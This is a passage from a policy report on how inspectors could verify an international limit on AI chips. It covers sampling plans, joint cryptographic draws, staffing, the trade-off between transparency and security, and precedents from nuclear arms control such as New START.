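All these formulas assume that inspectors draw chips at random from the whole list. That stops being true if they visit only some of the sites to save travel. Suppose the 100,000 chips are divided equally among 50 data centers, and the state has removed 1,000 of the 2,000 chips at one of them. If inspectors pick 3 sites at random, they have a 3 in 50, or 6 percent, chance of visiting that site. Their chance of detecting the shortfall is therefore about 6 percent, whether they check 100 chips at each site or all 2,000.

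If the state had instead removed 20 chips from every site, the same 300 checks would have detected the shortfall 95 percent of the time. A state that intends to cheat can choose how many chips to remove from each site, so inspectors have to plan for the pattern that is hardest to detect.

Two-stage sampling makes the problem explicit. Inspectors first draw sites and then draw chips within each site. If only one site has a shortfall:

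detection probability = chance of visiting that site × chance of finding a missing chip there

If one of 50 sites is missing half its chips, inspectors who visit that site and check five of its registered chips at random have a 97 percent chance of finding one missing. Checking more chips there barely raises that chance, while each additional site they visit adds two percentage points to their chance of visiting the right one. They would have to visit 48 of the 50 sites to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

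Inspectors could also spread the visits over time. If they picked 3 sites at random from all 50 each month, they would have a 52 percent chance of reaching the affected site within a year and a 95 percent chance within about four years. A fixed rotation would cover every site in 17 months, but an operator who had just been inspected would know that the inspectors would not return for more than a year.

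When inspectors can get to every site, dividing the sample evenly works best. Checking six chips at each of the 50 sites makes a sample of 300. If one site has lost half its chips, inspectors will detect this about 98 percent of the time. If the missing chips are spread thinly across sites, this method works as well as a random draw from the whole list. Real sites differ in size, so inspectors could visit the largest every time and choose randomly among the rest. Every site should have some chance of selection. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while these remain a small part of the market, but under a treaty, such an exemption would give a cheating state a way to hide chips.

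Racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, raise the same difficulty inside a building. The IAEA uses two-stage sampling plans at this level, for example for fuel assemblies stored in baskets. Suppose 2,000 chips sit in 50 racks of 40, and two of the racks are full of dummies. If inspectors open 10 racks and check three chips in each, they have a 36 percent chance of opening a rack of dummies. If they instead draw 30 chips at random from the whole floor, they have a 71 percent chance of finding a dummy, but they have to open about 23 racks. The second method is more likely to detect dummies, but it disrupts more of the data center and lets the inspectors see more of it.

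### A draw that both sides can trust

The host could suspect inspectors who chose the racks themselves of using the inspection to see something secret, and the inspectors could suspect a host with any influence on the choice of steering them away from the missing chips. CNAS proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, draw identifiers on its own every two weeks. That suits a regulator checking companies, but a rival state would want proof that the draw was random.

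A standard cryptographic method lets the two sides draw a random sample together. Each side secretly picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it, a short code that is easy to compute from the number but practically impossible to reverse. After exchanging codes, both sides reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its code. They then combine the numbers and feed the result into an agreed program that picks entries from the registry. Neither side can steer the outcome, because each committed to its number before learning the other's.

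The method needs two further rules. The state has to hand over a fixed copy of the registry before anyone reveals a number, or it could edit the list to suit the draw. The agreement also has to count a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection, because the side that reveals second can work out the result before revealing its own number and might back out. The two sides could use one draw to choose the site and a second, after the team has arrived, to choose the racks.

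### A visit from notice to report

Inspectors have to give less notice than the state would need to bring missing chips back. A thousand chips fit in 125 standard servers, which a few trucks could return from a nearby site within a day. The IAEA carries out some inspections with no notice. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines short-notice random inspections with mailbox declarations, in which the operator submits operating data in near real time. A data center could similarly file a daily list of the chips present, under repair or in transit. Because the list would be filed before inspectors arrived, the operator could not invent a repair afterward to explain a missing chip.

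The inspectors enter under managed access, meaning agreed limits on what they may see or record. They compare the building with its floor plan and count the racks. Then the two sides make the second draw, and the operator's technicians take the inspectors to the selected chips.

Inspectors next read each chip's identifier and compare it with the registry. They can often read it physically or digitally, as Shavit notes. A digital reading is faster, but it passes through the operator's computer, which could report a false identifier. For a physical reading, a technician has to shut down the server and slide it out.

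A matching label does not prove that the object is a working chip. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with smuggling Supermicro servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them (Fortune, 2026). The dummies allegedly deceived auditors from the US Department of Commerce. The lead defendant, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, according to a later Fortune article (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes on-site inspections for exported chips, treats the case as a warning for inspectors.

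A good sample gives inspectors a high chance of picking a defective item, which the IAEA calls the selection probability. They also need a high identification probability, the chance of recognizing the item as defective once they have picked it. If 1 percent of the chips are dummies and inspectors recognize only half of the dummies they see, a sample of 300 detects the fraud 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if they recognize every one. If they read only labels and every dummy has the right label, they will never detect the fraud, however large the sample.

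Besides reading a chip's label, inspectors can examine it with a high-resolution camera, which helps reveal tampering. They can have the chip run a standard calculation and time it, since a dummy cannot run it and an older chip would be too slow. They can also send the chip a fresh random number to sign with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart report that H100s have such a key but that it is unclear how well the chip protects the key.

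Shavit suggests taking chips to a neutral site for inspection, after the operator has removed sensitive parts such as storage. That keeps foreign inspectors out of the data center. CNAS proposes a similar mail-in system for exported chips. But inspecting a chip off-site shows only that the owner can produce it. To confirm that the chip was in the declared building, inspectors would have to see it there or set a deadline too short for the owner to fetch it from elsewhere.

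Because the stronger tests take longer, inspectors could apply them to only part of the sample. The IAEA does this with its nested plans, which combine many quick measurements with a few precise ones.

Some checks will fail even if the state is honest. If 0.5 percent of registry entries contain mistakes, a sample of 300 will contain at least one mismatch 78 percent of the time. The IAEA generally wants a false alarm probability of about 1 percent, so an inspectorate can't treat every mismatch as a violation. The IAEA calls a mismatch a discrepancy and looks first for an innocent cause. An operator might produce a repair record dated before the notice, or find the chip in the next rack. Under the export proposal, the final report would list the chips verified, the discrepancies, and the explanations or corrective actions.

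If a discrepancy remains unexplained, inspectors can draw a larger sample to estimate more precisely how many chips are missing. If three of the 300 chips in the first sample are missing without explanation, the estimate for all 100,000 is about 1,000 missing, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 2,900.

### How much staff time it takes

Estimates of staff time differ widely. Shavit's figure of at least 1,000 chips per inspector per year allows nearly two hours for each chip, while CNAS's ten minutes covers only examining a chip that its owner has already removed and sent in. For on-site inspections, it is reasonable to assume that two inspectors need 20 minutes for each chip, including the wait while a technician pulls out the server, and that each inspector also spends one eight-hour day traveling and another on entry, the floor plan and the final report. The two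 cases considered are a team of six visiting a single large site and pairs of inspectors visiting 50 smaller ones.

| Shortfall to detect, of 100,000 chips | Chips checked | Inspector-days, one site | Inspector-days, 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 17 | 205 |
| 1% | 300 | 37 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 2,952 | 258 | 446 |

With 50 sites, travel and formalities take up most of the time, so checking 300 chips takes hardly longer than checking 60. Nine inspectors, each spending 100 days a year in the field, could visit all 50 sites every quarter at the 1 percent level. That is a small staff for a treaty between major powers, and moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce it further.

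At a single site, the 0.1 percent level would require checking 2,952 chips, which would take six inspectors about 41 working days. That would give an operator plenty of time to move chips into racks the team had not yet reached. To prevent this, the inspectorate would have to send a much larger team or watch the exits.

### Chips that move between visits

A visit shows where the chips are on one day. Suppose a state removes 1,500 H100s from a declared site for eight days, about long enough for the training run that the draft treaty forbids, and then puts them back. Inspectors who come on one random day in each 90-day quarter have a 9 percent chance of arriving while the chips are away. In Shavit's design, a record of the run would stay on the chip for a later inspector to find, but inspectors who only check that the chips are present would find no trace of the run once the chips are back.

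States could try to close this gap with a movement freeze, which would bar the host from moving AI chips into or out of any declared site from the moment of notice until the inspectors leave. A freeze would stop the host from returning missing chips in time for the visit, and it would reveal nothing more about the data center to inspectors. But it would delay deliveries and repairs. If 14 chips fail each day, as in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip data center, 70 would be awaiting repair after a five-day visit. Someone would also have to confirm that the host obeys the freeze at sites without inspectors.

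Simultaneous visits guard against what the IAEA calls borrowing, which means moving the same material between two facilities so that inspectors count it twice. Borrowing is already harder with chips because the registry lists uniquely identified chips at each site, so the operator would also have to forge labels. Inspecting all 50 sites on the same day would make borrowing nearly impossible. It takes no more inspector-days than a series of visits, but it requires 100 inspectors at once, and the host has to admit foreign teams to every site that day.

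Neither method would catch the eight-day absence if the chips were back before the notice arrived. To catch it, inspectors need the cameras and perimeter controls that Scher and Thiergart propose. They could also seal racks after reading the chips inside. On the next visit they would check the seal, which takes moments, and read the chips again only if someone had opened the rack. But repairs would break many of the seals. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a rack of 40 has about a 39 percent chance of needing a repair in any quarter. Inspectors would then have to rely on camera recordings to know what the technician did.

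Continuous monitoring is far more intrusive than a few visits a year. Foreign equipment stays in the building, and its recordings can reveal who comes and goes, when new hardware arrives and how often hardware fails. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification at declared sites. At more sensitive facilities, it would allow foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated equipment, which the host might try to fool.

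Simple inspections are much closer to ready than inspections that could catch a determined state cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive. It also cites an AI audit framework by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the framework's highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception.

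### Chips that are not on the list

A sample drawn from the registry can't reveal unregistered chips, so inspectors have to look for those by sampling the data center floor. They choose random positions in the racks, identify the chip in each one and look it up in the registry, much as financial auditors pick items from a warehouse shelf and trace them back to the books. The same formula applies, so if 1 percent of the chips on the floor are unregistered, a sample of 300 random positions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Scher and colleagues note that power draw, heat and network traffic also give clues about a data center's operations. A site that used much more power than its declared chips could explain would deserve a closer search. But a floor sample covers only the rooms that inspectors can enter, and no sample covers undeclared sites.

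## Why letting inspectors in is costly for states and companies

An inspection is more convincing when inspectors see more of the building, return more often and leave cameras in place. But each of these also gives them more chances to learn things unrelated to the number of chips. A state that has honestly declared every chip may therefore still refuse inspectors, and its rivals will struggle to distinguish it from a state that is hiding chips.

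### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit arms because the inspections that would prove their compliance can reveal too much. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and two rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome that arming would have produced. The usual explanation for why they rarely do so is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

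Their model has two states that bargain repeatedly. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to know whether it is doing so. Each round runs as follows:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as a military strike, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.
2. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
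3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in new arms. The investment may succeed, in which case everyone finds out at once.
4. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt. It is more likely to do so if the other state is open.

If the agreement breaks down, a state that let inspectors in may also do worse in a war or arms race, and its rival better, because the rival has seen inside its facilities.

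A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access meets two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They must also learn so little militarily useful information that their government would rather keep the deal than exploit what they learned, which is the security requirement.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is:

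[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the largest reward a cheating state could lose. G is what a cheating state gains from becoming newly armed rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

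Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent. The monitoring state then needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the cheat could arm faster, with λ at 20 percent, the monitoring state would need about a 63 percent chance. Suppose also that any access giving more than a 50 percent chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. A deal would then be possible with λ at 10 percent but not at 20 percent.

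In this model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could open up until cheating was almost certain to fail, without losing anything.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker and assumes that inspections cost nothing to run. Its main version lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. This assumption fits a chip registry poorly, since even a few clerical errors would produce a mismatch in most samples. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished.

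### The historical evidence

Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programs, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Before the United States invaded in 2003, senior American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons, and following Shavit's audit rule would have led them to the same conclusion.

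Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them and spies could easily see the work. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, and its Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level." Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

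During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that satellites could count. The main exception that Coe and Vaynman examine is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty used narrower inspections that both sides considered safe.

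The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter. But the evidence that the trade-off decided them comes largely from what officials wrote and said at the time, and Soviet records are thinner than Western ones. The 1987 treaty also raises a difficulty for the theory. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength, which meant inspectors could learn less that mattered than the leaders had thought. Leaders who already want an agreement may judge the same risk to be smaller, so it is hard to tell whether the trade-off was mild enough to allow the treaty or only seemed mild because Soviet leaders wanted one.

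Other writers see politics as the first obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of proving compliance without aiding espionage matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Panda and McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) finds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home as well as abroad. Coe and Vaynman, however, argue that domestic politics is so difficult because of the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets, since each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

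### What an inspector could learn in a data center

In this theory, the harm from letting inspectors in depends on how closely they must look and what other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material, which takes place slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly on many military bases. A data center with 100,000 chips is more like the first case, while 16 chips in a defense laboratory are more like the second.

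*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. In Daley's summary of their comparison, missile silos are easy to tell from civilian buildings, while a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A limit on all AI chips avoids part of this problem, because inspectors count every chip whatever its use. But to count them all, inspectors have to enter both commercial and military buildings.

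The table lists what they might learn there, and whether they need it to count chips.

| Information | Use to a rival or competitor | Needed for a chip count? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location | Planning a strike or break-in | Yes |
| Building layout | Finding the most valuable rooms | In part, to check for hidden rooms |
| Power and cooling | Choosing which equipment to disable | No, but total power use can expose unreported chips |
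| Physical security | Getting past guards and locks | No, unless inspectors install cameras or seals |
| Total capacity | Estimating how much AI work the owner can do | Yes |
| Links between chips | Copying the design of a large cluster | No, though the 2025 draft treaty asks for them |
| Customers | Learning who depends on the site | No |
| Military use | Identifying sites that support armed forces | No, if the limit covers all chips |

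Data centers face a real risk of attack, but declaring the address of a large commercial one adds little to that risk because adversaries can already find it. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran did not need an inspection regime to find these buildings. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that frontier data centers have fixed, known addresses and that an adversary can locate and measure them. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection involves no trade-off if a rival's intelligence agencies already have everything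 the inspection might accidentally reveal.

Details of a data center's interior are more sensitive. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a single component that would have shut a data center for months if it had succeeded. An engineer on an inspection team might recognize such a component while walking past.

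To limit what inspectors learn, a state could let them record only identifiers and counts. Technicians could bring the selected servers to a bare room near the entrance, where inspectors would read the identifiers without seeing the rest of the site. This would confirm that registered chips are present, but inspectors would have to walk the floor to find unregistered ones. A state could allow the narrow inspection routinely and floor tours much less often, with screens hiding the power and cooling equipment during tours.

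A state can't hide its total capacity from inspectors, because that is what they come to check. A state with far fewer working chips than its rivals believe would be in Britain's position between the wars, and Harack and colleagues mention the risk that verification could expose a bluff. A neutral inspectorate might help by telling other governments only whether the state was within its limit. Coe and Vaynman say that such a body would in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia provide verification for AI, but Australia is a military ally of the United States, so China might not trust it to do either.

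### Whose secrets are at risk

The owners and users of a data center worry about different things, and some protections help only one of them.

A military worries most about revealing which sites it depends on. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that consider AI chips crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. If a site is secret, disclosing even its address harms the military that uses it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. It provided for thorough monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases, and Coe and Vaynman argue that access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future war.

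States could similarly keep sensitive work in separate halls that inspectors do not enter. Brookings' *The future of data centers* describes high-security centers that some states already use for military and intelligence work. But a state could also hide chips in a closed hall. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a hall with a 10-megawatt power supply could run about 6,700 of them. If they were H100s, they could take about two days to complete a training run that the 2025 draft treaty forbids. Inspectors could estimate the maximum number of chips by metering the power line from outside, so closed halls might suit a treaty with a generous limit. Under a strict limit, they would leave too much compute unchecked.

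Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. They also describe hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without learning where they are. That could help militaries, but the verifier could no longer simply visit a declared address and count the chips.

An AI developer has more to fear from theft than from missiles. Its most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods. An inspector can't see these by looking at a chip, but someone on the inspection team could leave a device behind or persuade an employee to help steal them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely targets for Chinese and Russian theft and sabotage, and an article in Lawfare suggests that regulators set standards for facility access, staff screening and the vetting of hardware that enters the building.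 Foreign inspectors would be awkward exceptions to all three. The host could reduce the risk by supplying the inspectors' tools, but then the inspectors would have to trust the host's tools. Instead, the two sides could bring identical sets, and each side could choose one set at random to take apart.

For a cloud operator, which rents out chips, the main worries are interruptions and reputation. If inspectors check 300 of 100,000 chips, and technicians shut down the eight-chip server holding each one for 20 minutes, the operator loses about 800 chip-hours, or half a minute of the site's total output. But removing one server can halt a training run that uses thousands of others, unless a spare is ready to take over. The operator would therefore want to choose the hour of each check, while inspectors would want to give as little notice as possible.

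Customers may not know about the treaty until inspectors arrive. In a shared data center, a name on a locked cage could reveal that a bank or a ministry keeps its systems there. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the names, so the operator can cover the names. Reassuring customers that no one touched their data is harder, and a customer who is not convinced can move to an operator in a country outside the treaty.

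Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out these differences because it assumes that a single state bears the costs of inspection and gets the benefits of the deal. With AI chips, the government might gain security while a company loses customers. The government could compensate the company or legally require it to give inspectors access, but the company would still have reason to lobby against the treaty before the government signed it.

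### Does better analysis make access more dangerous?

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the familiar problems of verification reinforce one another in AI. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it shares less. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, as some did in the debates over a nuclear test ban. Stricter verification requires more access, which renews the state's fear. Daley expects AI to speed up this cycle because AI can draw more conclusions from the same data. For example, regular reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

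Daley's example is a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Its monitors would need to know how operators use their chips, which reveals much more than the number of chips. Even there, better analysis can still leave room for agreement, because it lets inspectors reach the same confidence with less access. But it also lets them learn more secrets from whatever access they have. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, inspectors need access of at least 40 to be confident, and the host can safely allow up to 60. If better analysis lowered the inspectors' minimum to 25 and the host's limit to 45, a deal would still be possible. If it lowered the host's limit to 20 instead, no level of access would satisfy both sides.

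Which number falls further depends on the technology and on how states use it. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, poses three questions about any new technology: how it affects what states can monitor on their own, how well it lets them show that they control the information collected, and how it affects concealment. Software that finds data centers in satellite images helps states monitor on their own, and a state that can already see a rival's large sites needs less access to them. Software that combines inspection records with power use, job advertisements and customs data makes information harder to control, because a harmless fact can become revealing when a rival combines it with others.

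How much a chip registry reveals depends largely on how often the operator reports. A list of serial numbers every 90 days shows little beyond the growth in the operator's chip stock. Daily lists would help inspectors on surprise visits, but they would also show how often chips fail and when new ones arrive. To avoid this, the operator could send only a hash of each day's list, as in the random draw. It would reveal the list itself only if inspectors came that day, so the lists for other days would stay secret.

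Daley calls for "filterability," meaning that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether data center monitoring can do this against a determined state. It should be easier for a chip count, where the host can read all of the inspectors' notes before they leave. But neither side can erase what inspectors remember, and a rival may later analyze stored records with better tools. A list of chips loses value as owners replace the chips, while a floor plan may stay accurate for decades.

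Daley is right that a better monitor can make agreement harder, but the argument does not show that this usually happens. It is based on nuclear history and reasoning about AI, with no example yet of an AI agreement going through such a cycle.

### Leaders and laggards

States also differ in how much they would gain from monitoring each other. Daley thinks two states are most likely to accept monitoring when neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Each then gains from early warning of what the other is doing. A state that expects its lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage has less reason to join, because early warning would give its rival time to respond. The state that is behind may welcome monitoring for the same reason.

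The US think tank NIPP (2026) distrusts limits on AI, arguing that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down. It also considers it a mistake to count and cap AI like a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs. But NIPP names compute as one of those inputs, so a chip count would measure something it considers important. Its objection is stronger against a cap, which would also limit civilian uses. CNAS (2025) wants even friendly states to remain behind the United States in compute, and recommends safeguards on American data center projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia so that neither country takes the lead.

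The leading and lagging sides also have different secrets to protect. A leader may be happy for its rival to know its total compute, since a large total can deter, but it does not want to show how it builds and runs its largest clusters. A laggard has less know-how to protect, but its total may reveal how weak it is.

Reciprocity is difficult when one side has many more chips. Suppose the leader has 10 million chips at 200 sites and the laggard has 1 million at 20. If each allows 20 site visits a year, the leader's inspectors can see every one of the laggard's sites, while the laggard's inspectors see only a tenth of the leader's. The laggard can call that arrangement useless. The two sides could instead aim for equal assurance, such as a 95 percent chance of detecting that 10,000 chips are missing. Inspectors would then have to check about 3,000 of the leader's chips but only about 300 of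 the laggard's, which the leader can call unfair.

States do not have to settle this with equal numbers of inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state makes concessions on other matters in return for compliance, and a leader could likewise accept more inspections in return for something it wants. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that negotiators should reconsider certain assumptions, including that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. Still, legislators can compare inspection counts more easily than they can judge a complicated exchange.

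### Could political will overcome the problem?

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist, and that enough political will could make ambitious agreements possible. But they assume this will and examine what states could do with it, so their study offers no evidence that governments will consider the access worth the drawbacks.

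Coe and Vaynman's model suggests how that could happen. If governments came to fear an AI race more, they would gain more by avoiding it, which would raise S in the formula. In the earlier example, if S were 15 instead of 10 and a cheat could still arm quickly, the detection chance needed would fall from about 63 percent to 33 percent. That is below the 50 percent at which access became unsafe, so a deal would be possible.

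The effect depends on what governments fear. If they think advanced AI would escape anyone's control, a state gains little by building it in secret, so G falls and a deal becomes easier. If they think it would let its owner dominate everyone else, G rises and they need stricter inspections, which bring more exposure. In the same example, with S at 15, raising G from 40 to 70 would raise the required detection chance to about 83 percent. Both beliefs treat AI as extremely powerful, so alarm about AI does not by itself make governments more willing to admit inspectors.

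These values depend on what leaders believe about AI and about each other, so no one can derive them from the model. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate both the danger of inspections and the danger of going without them. It is easier to measure how much inspectors would learn. A government could send its own engineers through a data center under the proposed rules, then ask them to write down everything they noticed and use their notes to plan an attack or a theft. If their plan was no better than one another team made from satellite images and public records, the government would have less reason to fear a foreign team following the same route.

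## How inspectors gained and lost access under arms control treaties

Governments have let foreign inspectors into missile bases, uranium plants and private chemical factories despite the risk to their secrets. They have also shut inspectors out again, in one case after nine years of routine visits. The record covers only a handful of treaties over about sixty years, and the schemes that negotiators abandoned were never tried. But it shows how states responded when inspectors asked for access, which design studies and bargaining models can't show.

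### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Neither side would have had tests to declare, so inspectors would have visited places where seismographs had recorded a suspicious tremor. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the visits should work.

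Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about the number. Statistics could not have settled the disagreement. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year on Soviet territory and one of them was a test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the site of the test, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If five of the 50 were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 28 and 55 percent. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, which would have improved these figures, but seven visits would still have left a good deal of doubt. Each extra visit would also have given the other side another look at Soviet territory.

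The talks failed to produce a full ban. The treaty that the two powers and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) says that the treaty therefore did little to slow the growth of nuclear arsenals. Governments that could not agree on inspecting data centers might similarly limit only the very large sites that satellites can see.

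### New START

The 2010 New START treaty is the closest in design to the chip registry. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side declared the coordinates of its bases and of its storage and repair sites, supplied site diagrams, and reported the type, number and location of its weapons, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Every missile, launcher and bomber had its own identifier. The two sides updated the figures twice a year and notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status.

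Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones, and both used all 18 in the first year. At a missile base, the host first declared how many warheads sat on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. They never saw a bare warhead, because the host could prepare the missile out of their sight and cover each warhead. The escort chose a viewing spot no more than five meters away, and each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look. Inspectors could measure rigid covers beforehand, which made it harder to hide two warheads under one cover.

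The two sides argued for years even over the covers. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, Russia agreed to let inspectors take extra measurements of the covers on one type of missile, examine the covers and use seals. According to a text published by the US Defense Department, the purpose was to confirm that the cover sat on the inspected missile exactly as it had at an earlier demonstration.

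A data center operator could similarly screen off everything in a rack except the chip that inspectors wanted to see. Fakes would be a bigger problem for chips than they were for missiles, though. New START counted every reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead, against the limit, so a host that displayed a fake one only used up part of its own allowance. In a chip registry, a fake can conceal that a real chip has been moved elsewhere.

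The treaty also included a movement freeze. Inspectors named the site only after they arrived in the country. If it was a storage or repair site, the host then had an hour to stop removing missiles and any container large enough to hide one.

Inspectors could count the warheads on at most ten missiles a year. If 5 percent of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have had a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. Morić and Korda say that the inspections could not detect every deception and were meant to build confidence gradually.

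The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) points out that START I allowed 28 inspections a year across about 70 facilities, while New START covered 35 facilities in Russia. The maximum share that inspectors could visit in a year therefore rose from about 40 percent to about 51. However, the Heritage Foundation's *New START* argues that only two of START I's main verification provisions survived relatively intact. American inspectors lost their permanent presence at Votkinsk, the plant that made Russia's mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it, promising instead to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. Continuous monitoring of chip factories, on which the 2025 draft treaty depends, could be just as hard to keep.

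### How New START inspections ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, as the Defense News article *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reports. Russia later refused to resume them. It cited problems with its own inspectors' access to American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The two governments planned to discuss this at a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia canceled the meeting the day before.

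In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. American satellites and other intelligence could support the first judgment, but the United States could no longer tell whether small violations had occurred. A rival's satellites would probably leave similar doubts about AI chips, since they could reveal a large new data center but not a few thousand extra chips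 inside an old one.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman complained in late September that talks should already have begun.

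Morić and Korda propose doing without inspectors for now. States would resume exchanging data and help each other count weapons by satellite, for instance by opening silo doors as a satellite passes overhead. Morić and Korda expect this to be easier to negotiate than inspections because Russia opposes intrusive ones. SALT II, a 1979 treaty, is a precedent. It never came into force, but both superpowers observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can't count AI chips in the same way, because the chips sit in racks indoors and an operator can't usefully display 100,000 of them to a satellite.

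### What Iraq changed in nuclear safeguards

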